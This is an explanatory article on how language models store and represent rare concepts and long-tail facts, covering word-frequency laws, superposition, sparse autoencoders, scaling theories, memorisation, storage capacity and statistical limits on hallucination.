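# How neural networks represent rare concepts and long-tail knowledge

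## What counts as a rare concept, and what could go wrong with it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next. A few subjects appear constantly in that text, while most appear only occasionally. The many rare ones, such as minor towns, obscure minerals and the siblings of famous footballers, make up its long tail. Researchers study how a network handles these subjects by scoring its answers to questions about them, or by looking for the internal activity that represents a particular one.

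Testing a model's answers and searching its internal activity can give different results. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name streets in many of them. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found internal units that respond to a particular borough for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model may represent the others in a less tidy form, or the search may have missed them. Much of the evidence on rare concepts fits both explanations, and researchers also define "rare" in different ways.

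### Counting rarity

Word frequencies roughly obey Zipf's law. Rank the words of a long text from commonest to rarest, and the frequency $n$ of the word at rank $r$ is about

$$n \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,$$

so the second word occurs half as often as the first and the third a third as often. Some arithmetic shows how lopsided this is. Take a million different items and a billion mentions, and let the law hold exactly with $\alpha = 1$. The top item then gets about 69 million mentions, the thousandth about 69,000, and the millionth 69. The first thousand items take just over half of all mentions. Some 93% of the items occur fewer than 1,000 times each, and together they account for less than a fifth of the text.

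Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of Zipf's law to 31,075 texts, and the best version fit only about 40% of them acceptably. Among very infrequent words, frequency falls even more steeply, with an exponent above two, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*. But training data has the same general shape. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted names in Dolma, the 11-terabyte open text collection behind the OLMo models. About two-thirds of the English named entities they looked up occur fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occur more than 100,000 times.

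Whether a concept is rare depends on whether we measure its share of the training text or its number of examples, because a small share can still be many examples. A concept that appears once in every ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) appears 200,000 times in two trillion tokens, a normal amount of training text for a recent model.

The choice of what to count also matters. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For Dante's birthplace, it counts documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting either name alone is easier, but those counts no longer tracked the models' accuracy when the two names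 appeared together in fewer than five documents, because a common name can be part of a very rare fact. The joint count is noisy too. In a sample of 300 matching documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, use a finer count, within each stretch of text that a model processes at one time in training. Their measure of how simply a model encodes a relation also correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appear together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appears. Templeton and colleagues searched for each concept's name with a space on either side, so the verb "lead" counts as the metal.

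Many studies measure rarity without counting mentions in the training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced a widely used set of 14,000 questions called PopQA, ranks subjects by monthly page views on Wikipedia. It uses page views because finding every mention of an entity in billions of tokens takes enormous computation, and the makers of models such as GPT-3 do not release their training data. But page views measure how often people look up a subject, which can differ from how often it appears in a model's training data.

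The correlation between a concept's popularity and its frequency in text varies across studies. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.814 between popularity and frequency in The Pile, a large training collection, over 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.34 between page views and frequency in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The most informative comparison for the tail is in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), which compares page views with counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. The average rank correlation was 0.755 over all entities but 0.10 among the 200 rarest of each type, and it was practically zero for rare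 people and places.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The full sample consists of only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type. The gap between the groups inflates the correlation across the full sample, while the narrow range within each group lowers the correlation there. Still, the correlation among the most common entities alone was 0.41, four times that among the rarest. Page views can separate famous things from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure things appears more often in a model's training data.

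### Features and superposition

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents a meaningful property as a direction in this space, called a feature, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A concept is a thing or category in the world or in human thought, such as helium or the borough of Camden. Features are part of the model, and a concept may not have one of its own.

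Individual artificial neurons seldom correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, would explain this. A space with $D$ dimensions has only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but when $D$ is large it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use these to represent the additional features.

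The price is interference. Let two features have directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ of length one, with an overlap $\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.1$, and let their strengths be $f_1$ and $f_2$. The activations are then $\mathbf{x} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2$, and reading off the first feature gives

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_1 = f_1 + 0.1\,f_2 .$$

The error occurs only when the second feature is present. Rare features therefore seldom interfere with others, and a network can pack them tightly. However, tight packing makes the rare features themselves more vulnerable to interference. Badhe and colleagues describe theoretical work in which infrequent features have the largest overlaps, so common features obscure them.

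### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, they have to be separated before they can be counted. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Templeton and colleagues call these units features, but a latent may not match a direction the model uses, so separate terms are safer.

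The encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each latent $i$. The decoder gives each latent a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds the directions up in proportion to those strengths:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ to lower the average of

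$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower it without using fewer latents, by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate. Sparsity makes the task possible because many combinations of a million latents could produce the same few thousand numbers, and the penalty favours the combinations that use a handful.

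Neither term in the training loss directly rewards latents for matching concepts. If a latent responds only to helium, that is a by-product of reconstructing activations with few active latents. Neither term depends on the model's output either, so Bricken and colleagues checked separately that switching a latent off changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A latent is called dead if it stays off throughout a large sample. Over ten million tokens, about 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. However, a sample of this size can make working latents for rare concepts look dead. A latent that correctly detects something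 that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would have about a 90% chance of looking dead in this test.

SAEs provide another measure of rarity, the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and it can also disagree with the others. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. The main latent for Arabic script also fires on other text, which accounts for 19% of the tokens where it is active, and it misses instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires. A latent that rarely fires may represent a rare concept or a small part of a common one.

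### Four conditions behind one symptom

If a test suggests that a model lacks a rare concept, the simplest explanation is that the model never stored it. In that case, the weights hold nothing specific to the concept, and no prompt or instrument could reveal it.

The model may instead have stored the concept weakly. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and on average a fact's contribution to these adjustments is proportional to how often it occurs. Rare facts, as Badhe and colleagues put it, produce sparse and erratic updates, which later updates from common material can overwrite. The concept is then under-learned, meaning that only a faint or noisy trace of it remains.

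A model can also store something and fail to produce it. One OLMo model that He and colleagues tested accepts that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejects the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain this, since the team tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and counted a fact as recognised if any one of them worked. The weights contain some trace of the fact, but the model retrieves it only when starting from the famous name. The model may instead have stored only a one-way association, in which case this is partly a failure of storage. Sampling can also hide what a model has stored. Common sampling methods discard the least likely next tokens, and Badhe and colleagues point out that the right token for a rare fact is often among them.

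Finally, the model may have stored the concept well, but the instrument may fail to detect it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together would identify New York City without a latent devoted to it. Someone looking for a New York City latent would report that the concept was missing, even though the two latents fully represent that information.

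A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the concept, represents it weakly, or can't access it. A missing latent could mean any of these, or that nothing is wrong with the model and the instrument missed the concept. Only a combination of tests can narrow down the cause. The model lists the boroughs correctly, which rules out a failure to store or recall their names, and its answers about streets suggest that it knows more than the names. The missing latents are therefore more likely due to the instrument than to the model. When the model also gets a concept wrong, its answers can't be used to rule out the other explanations in this way.

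### Three ways to differ from people

Even if we could measure a model's concepts perfectly, we might find that its version of a rare concept differs from a person's. One possible explanation is noise. A network that sees only a handful of examples also learns their accidental details of wording and context, so a different handful would have produced a different version of the concept.

A model may also replace a rare concept with a more common related one. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models often give the dominant answer when a type of question has few possible answers, such as "red" when the question is about a colour. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known about the person, but it describes any particular individual poorly.

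Noise and pull usually occur together, and a formula from elementary statistics shows how they trade off. It is an analogy, not a description of how networks train. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of $n$ examples of a rare concept, $\mu$ the position of its common relative, and $k$ the weight that the relative carries:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n\bar{x} + k\mu}{n+k}.$$

With $k = 8$, the estimate lies 80% of the way towards the relative after two examples and 10% of the way after 72. When examples are very few, the pull towards the relative is so strong that the estimate barely depends on which examples turned up, so a model can be consistently wrong about something it has hardly learned.

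The remaining account is that the model uses a different abstraction, grouping things in a stable and useful way that people do not share. Some writers call such groupings "alien", a usage that goes back to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post was a personal interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah replied that it was pretty accurate. The post includes a graph of how easy models are to understand as they grow stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Near human level the concepts become crisp, and beyond it they stay crisp but become "quite alien", a stage labelled "Increasingly Alien Abstractions" on the graph.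 In the comments, Olah said he expected such abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them, though doing so would take increasing effort.

The graph was based on thin evidence from image classifiers, where newer networks seemed easier to read than older ones. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* that very small language models are easier to interpret than large ones. In the same discussion, the graph's maker, evidently Olah, called it a vague intuition from a talk in about 2017 and listed other possible explanations. One was superposition, meaning that a model may be hard to read because its features overlap, even if each feature is clear.

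The graph also concerns the strength of models, not the rarity of concepts, so it gives no reason to expect rare concepts to be alien. A model has had little practice with a rare concept, so its version is, if anything, more likely to be confused. Alien concepts are more plausible where a system has had far more practice than people have, as in chess, where one study looked for concepts that grandmasters lacked.

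The three accounts imply different outcomes for four possible tests. The entries below are deductions from the definitions, not experimental results. A seed is the random starting point of a training run.

| Account | Other seeds | More data on the concept | Agreement between models | Usefulness to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The representation changes from run to run | It settles and moves towards the human concept | Low; errors scatter | Little; removing it hardly harms predictions |
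| Pull towards commoner relatives | The same substitution recurs | The pull weakens as examples accumulate | High, including shared wrong answers | Helps on average, harms this concept |
| Different abstraction | The same grouping recurs | The grouping persists or sharpens | High among capable models | High; removing it harms predictions, and the human category cannot replace it |

Repeating a training run with new seeds can expose noise, but it can't distinguish a pull from a different abstraction, because both recur. Adding training data can, because only the pull should fade. Repeated runs are also informative about rare concepts only if the concept tested is rare enough. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from another seed and found an Arabic-script latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of its counterpart in the first model. But Arabic script made up 0.13% of the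 100 billion training tokens, which gave each model about 130 million tokens to learn from, so the match is little evidence about concepts with a few hundred mentions.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because much the same topics are rare in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections from different sources and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 in the document counts for a set of trivia questions. Two models from rival companies may share an odd grouping because it is useful or because both were trained on the same few pages.

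## Theory and controlled training: when a network stores a rare fact

A network has a fixed number of parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the average error over all the text. Storing a fact lowers the error only on predictions where the fact is relevant. Suppose two facts each reduce the error by the same amount when they are relevant, but one is relevant to one prediction in a thousand and the other to one in a million. Storing the first lowers the average error a thousand times as much, so a network without room for both does better by storing that one.

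A rare fact could therefore be missing because the training data contained too few examples of it, or because storing other material was a better use of the network's capacity. These two causes occur together in ordinary training, so researchers separate them by building artificial data in which they choose the number of facts and how often each one appears.

### Frequent skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network either has it or lacks it. Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let the share of predictions that depend on the $k$-th one follow a power law:

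$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\zeta(1+\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. A network that makes the best use of its training learns the quanta in this order. Once it has the first $n$, its remaining avoidable loss (the error that training tries to lower) comes from the quanta it still lacks:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

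With $\alpha = 1$ the constant is $\pi^2/6$. The first quantum matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15%, and the hundredth for 0.006%. A network with the first ten quanta covers about 94% of predictions, and one with the first hundred covers 99.4%. Each tenfold increase in $n$ cuts the uncovered share to roughly a tenth.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the network. It grows more slowly with the amount of data, because each new quantum is rarer than the last. Suppose a network needs at least 100 examples to learn a quantum. With $\alpha = 1$, a million training examples are enough for about the first 78 quanta, and a hundred times as many examples are enough for about the first 780.

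Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each one, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly as the team added data or widened the network, but each subtask had a rough amount of data or network width below which the network failed at it. The results were noisier when the team varied the width, possibly because the network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. If so, the rare skills that a network near its limit learns depend partly on chance.

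Natural text fits the theory less well. For the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083. Taken literally, this means a model needs about 4,000 times as many quanta to halve its avoidable loss, so the tail is much heavier than in the example with $\alpha = 1$. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, which suggests that a typical prediction depends on many quanta. The assumption that a model either has a quantum or lacks it suits a birthday better than a concept such as helium, which a model can know in part.

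The quantization model gives the order in which a network learns skills, but the time each skill takes may not be inversely proportional to its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times. The network made little progress on it until it had finished learning the common task, then improved quickly, a pattern the paper calls the domino effect.

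The cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which combines the contributions of all the examples. In a simplified model of training, this made the time needed to learn a rare skill roughly inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and always takes steps of the same size. The common skill contributes more to the gradient, so it determines nearly every sign until the network has learned it. The rare skill then determines the signs and gets full-sized steps. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, falls between the two.

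Liu and colleagues summarise the competition in one equation. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn. Then

$$\text{learning speed of skill } i \;\propto\; \frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $N_0$ represents the effort that noise wastes. When the common skills are finished, their terms disappear from the sum. A rare skill with $p_i$ well above $N_0$ then proceeds at nearly full speed, however rare it is compared with the others. A skill with $p_i$ far below $N_0$ still learns at a speed proportional to its frequency. The domino effect therefore helps moderately rare skills more than extremely rare ones. In simulations with many skills, the clean sequence appeared only when frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills. Facts in natural text have a much flatter distribution, so their rarity probably continues to slow their learning.

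### Sharing a direction or losing it

A network that has seen plenty of examples of a feature may still not represent it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with networks small enough to analyse completely. Such a network takes a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{x}$, compresses it into fewer numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

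The experimenters controlled each feature's sparsity (how often it is absent) and importance (how heavily the loss weights errors on it). They trained one network with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, with some interference between them, until it represented all five in a pentagon.

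The smallest case, with two features and a single dimension, shows where the switch comes from. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance $I$. The network can give the whole dimension to the first feature and always make the same guess about the second. Or it can put the features at opposite ends of the line, so that a positive number means the first and a negative number the second. Sharing causes errors only when both are present. The expected losses are

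$$\text{drop the second: } I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right), \qquad \text{share: } \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6},$$

and sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

Two equally important features should share the line if each is present less than 57% of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, the limit drops to 16%. Elhage and colleagues found such abrupt switches in their trained networks, where features moved between having their own dimension, sharing one, and having none.

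If only the second feature is rare, its rarity lowers the benefit of representing it and the interference by the same factor, so the two effects nearly cancel. A rare feature can therefore still be represented alongside one common feature. It is at risk of being dropped when there are many other candidates. A single dimension has only two directions, so if there is a third sparse feature, the network loses least by dropping the one with the smallest product of importance and frequency. A similar tradeoff applies to a sparse autoencoder with a limited number of latents.

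The toy networks had unlimited data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier work as limited to this regime, in which a network has too little capacity to fit its data and can't memorise it. The experiments therefore isolate crowding, since a network can drop a feature even after seeing enough examples of it. They don't show how a network handles a concept that appears only five times in total.

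### Why a good learner memorises

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that a learner with ample capacity should memorise rare examples in long-tailed data, even those that look useless. The argument concerns classification, such as naming the animal in a photograph. A class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as one species seen from below. In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once.

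Some of these single examples are outliers from groups so rare that the learner will probably never see them again. Others come from groups with frequencies around $1/n$, which have a fair chance of appearing in the next $n$ examples. Memorising the label is useful only for the second kind, but the learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example. In a long-tailed distribution, groups with frequencies near $1/n$ together make up a large share of the data, so a learner that ignores single examples to avoid the outliers loses accuracy on all of these groups.

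Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner usually gets it right when the example is in the training set but would be unlikely to get it right otherwise:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

When an item appears only once in the training data, failing to memorise that example adds $\tau_1$ to the learner's expected error, where $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of such items. Feldman calculates the effect for $n = 50{,}000$ examples drawn from 50,000 items under Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their item, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so an item seen once should appear about 0.5 times on average in another 50,000 draws. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fits these examples badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points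 higher than necessary.

Training methods that protect privacy offer some evidence for the theory, because they limit how much any single example can affect the trained network. Feldman cites experiments in which such methods reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without the protection. On photographs of house numbers, which vary more, accuracy was 82.7% with the protection and 92.8% without it. These drops in accuracy fit the theory, but the noise that such methods add could also lower accuracy in other ways.

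The theory requires labels that a learner can't work out from the rest of the data, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised about separate rare items to handle new combinations of them. Feldman also says that subpopulations depend on the learner's own representation and may not match categories people would recognise.

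### How many facts fit

A language model has much less storage capacity than Feldman's ideal learner. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models*, using generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Because these details are random, the information in them is easy to count. Picking one of 200 equally likely cities takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and all of a person's details, excluding the name, take 47.6 bits. The model's loss on the words that state these details is then used to estimate how many bits it has stored.

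Models with between one million and half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the biographical facts of roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures, or two million after 100. The wording varied between exposures, so a model could see a fact 1,000 times without seeing the same biography twice.

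The design of the network also mattered more when there were fewer exposures. At 1,000 exposures, several common designs stored about the same amount, but at 100, a version of the older GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as models built like LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open models.

The models could use most of the knowledge that these figures measure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model to answer questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The number of correct answers was close to the number of facts the model could complete in the original wording, and was lower by a factor of about 1.2 only in models that were at capacity. This result depended on varied wording in the training data. When every person had a single biography with fixed sentences, models stored nearly as many bits, but earlier work by the same pair found that they could use almost none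 of this knowledge to answer questions. An obscure fact often appears in only one or two wordings in natural text, so a model may store it and still be unable to answer questions about it.

Other text in the training set can also slow learning. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. Each useful biography still appeared 100 times, but the model stored about 20 times less of their content. The models learned almost nothing about the extra people, so those facts can't have used up the storage capacity. More likely, updates from the extra biographies kept disrupting what the model was learning about the useful people. With 1,000 exposures to each useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of 1.3. When the extra text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no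 damage.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that it helped to put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page as coming from Wikipedia. This reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though they didn't tell the model what the token meant. How well a model learns a rare fact can therefore depend on whether the fact comes from a recognisably reliable source.

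### A threshold on frequency

The junk in those experiments was nearly impossible to learn, whereas a model can always predict ordinary web text a little better by using a larger share of its capacity on it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with real web pages in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* and found that a fact could be too rare for a model to learn at all.

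In one experiment, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, with a varying share taken from 320,000 biographies. The model completed almost none of the facts correctly when the share was 25% or less, but its accuracy rose steadily above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

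To test whether more training would help, Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training text and trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. The model's accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which trained models on biographies alone, about 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model to capacity. A fact's share of the training text can evidently matter more than the number of times it appears.

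Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their weight. Consider what one more bit of capacity is worth. If the model spends it on a random fact that makes up a fraction $f$ of the training predictions, the average loss falls by $f$. If the model spends it on web text, the gain depends on how large the model already is. The loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ roughly as $A M^{-\alpha}$ plus a constant, so the gain from another bit is $A\alpha M^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When the biographies are a small part of the mixture, the model should store the fact only if

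$$f > A\alpha M^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

Below the threshold, each bit of the model's capacity is more useful for web text than for biographies, even if all the biographies would fit. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so an extra bit helps less there and rarer facts become worth storing. The quantization model gives the same exponent, since the frequency of the rarest skill that a network has room for also falls as $M^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

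The jump is abrupt because all the biographies are equally frequent, so they cross the threshold together. To measure how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and looked for the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. They had predicted 1.283 from the loss on web text. The measured exponent means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 or so.

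The same argument implies that discarding data can help, because removing some of the biographies while keeping their total share of the training data fixed makes each remaining one more frequent. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had close to zero accuracy. Training on only 56% of the people raised accuracy, still measured over all 1.28 million, to about 40%, but training on 62.5% left it near zero. With real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short restatements of the main facts increased the number of facts a model learned by a factor of up to 20.

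The knapsack argument assumes that training makes the best use of the available capacity, which may not be true in practice. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy also rose faster than exponentially as the biographies' share fell, so it is hard to tell whether a model will never learn a fact or would just need impractically long training. But the argument does explain why more exposures largely repaired the damage in the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and did not help here. Their junk text contained almost nothing worth storing, so with enough exposures the model could use its capacity for the useful facts.

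Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of real models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using the PopQA questions. As models in each family grew, the popularity a subject needed for 60% accuracy generally fell along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with a different slope for each family. Popularity was measured by Wikipedia page views, which track frequency very poorly among rare subjects, so the result supports the general trend more than any exact exponent. Kandpal and colleagues tested the role of frequency in natural text more directly by retraining a model with 4.8 billion parameters.

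### Errors and facts seen once

Even a model that stored every fact in its training set could be asked about facts that were not in it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* a lower limit on how often a model will get such facts wrong after pretraining, the stage in which it only learns to predict text. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training set.

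The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model has not seen. Suppose the training data is a random sample of birthday facts. Any example could have been the last one drawn, and it would have been new at that point if its fact appeared nowhere else in the sample. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn will be new. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

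A new person's birthday can't be worked out from anyone else's, so the model's guess will be right about once in 365 tries. The model could avoid the error by admitting ignorance. But pretraining teaches it to imitate text in which people mostly state birthdays, and to do so about as often as the text does. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $sr$ the singleton rate and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

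$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability and compares their share of real text with their share of the model's own output. If the shares differ, rescaling those probabilities could lower the training loss, so ordinary pretraining should keep $\delta$ small.

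If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons and $\delta = 0$, the error rate is at least 18.0%. The second term is 0.0055, because each person has 364 wrong dates, and the third is 0.0146. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, with an error rate of no more than 20.1% for these numbers. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum drops to 7.7%, so the common summary that 20% singletons means at least 20% errors applies only to very large samples.

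The singleton rate is a share of examples, which can differ greatly from the share of distinct facts. In Feldman's case of 50,000 draws from 50,000 items, singletons make up 17% of the examples but about two-thirds of the distinct items that appear.

The proof uses the number of singletons to estimate how many facts are missing from the data, so it does not show that models forget facts that appear only once. A model could store every singleton perfectly and still make all the errors that the bound requires, on people who never appear in the data. To find out whether a model retains a fact after one exposure, researchers have to test that fact directly, as in the biography experiments.

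The bound rests on strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains no errors, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the text contains mistakes or the questions come from a different distribution. However, the bound need not apply to facts that follow a pattern, since a model may infer a person's likely native language from their birthplace. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in training data and are rarely a source of model errors.

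An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or answers such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that theorem becomes vacuous when the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one assumes something about how probable the facts are. All of these results apply to calibrated models. A model can avoid the errors entirely by giving up calibration, answering only the questions it can answer correctly and otherwise responding "I don't know". Later training can push a model in that direction.

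### From random facts to concepts

Random biographies are useful because nothing in them can be guessed. If a model reliably gives an invented person's birthplace, it must have stored that fact, and the experimenters know exactly how often the fact appeared. Facts about rare concepts are seldom so independent of other facts. A model also learns something about helium from a text about argon, because the two gases share many properties. Counting only the passages that mention helium therefore understates the relevant training data, and a model may need fewer mentions to form a useful representation of helium than to store a random fact.

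Gu and colleagues also tested something closer to a concept than an arbitrary fact. In a collection of mathematical text, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. With nearly 100 million possible pairs of points, a small model could hardly have memorised the answers, so it needed to learn a procedure. It still learned almost nothing until the examples passed a certain frequency, and this threshold again depended on the model's size. Thresholds are therefore not limited to arbitrary facts, although slope, unlike most concepts, has a single exact definition.

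Experiments with random facts can measure whether a model has learned a fact, and how its size and training data affect that, but they tell us less about how its concepts differ from a person's. The experimenters assign birth cities at random, so the imaginary people have no hidden grouping from which a model could form a different abstraction. The experiments also give us little chance to observe a rare concept being pulled towards more common related ones, because no imaginary person is more typical than another.

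The knapsack argument does suggest how a pull toward the typical could arise in richer data. The features a rare mineral shares with other minerals are worth storing because they are useful whenever any of those minerals comes up, but the details that set it apart are useful only when that mineral appears, so they may fall below the threshold. A model that allocated its capacity this way would describe the rare mineral as a typical one, though a large enough model would not make this mistake.

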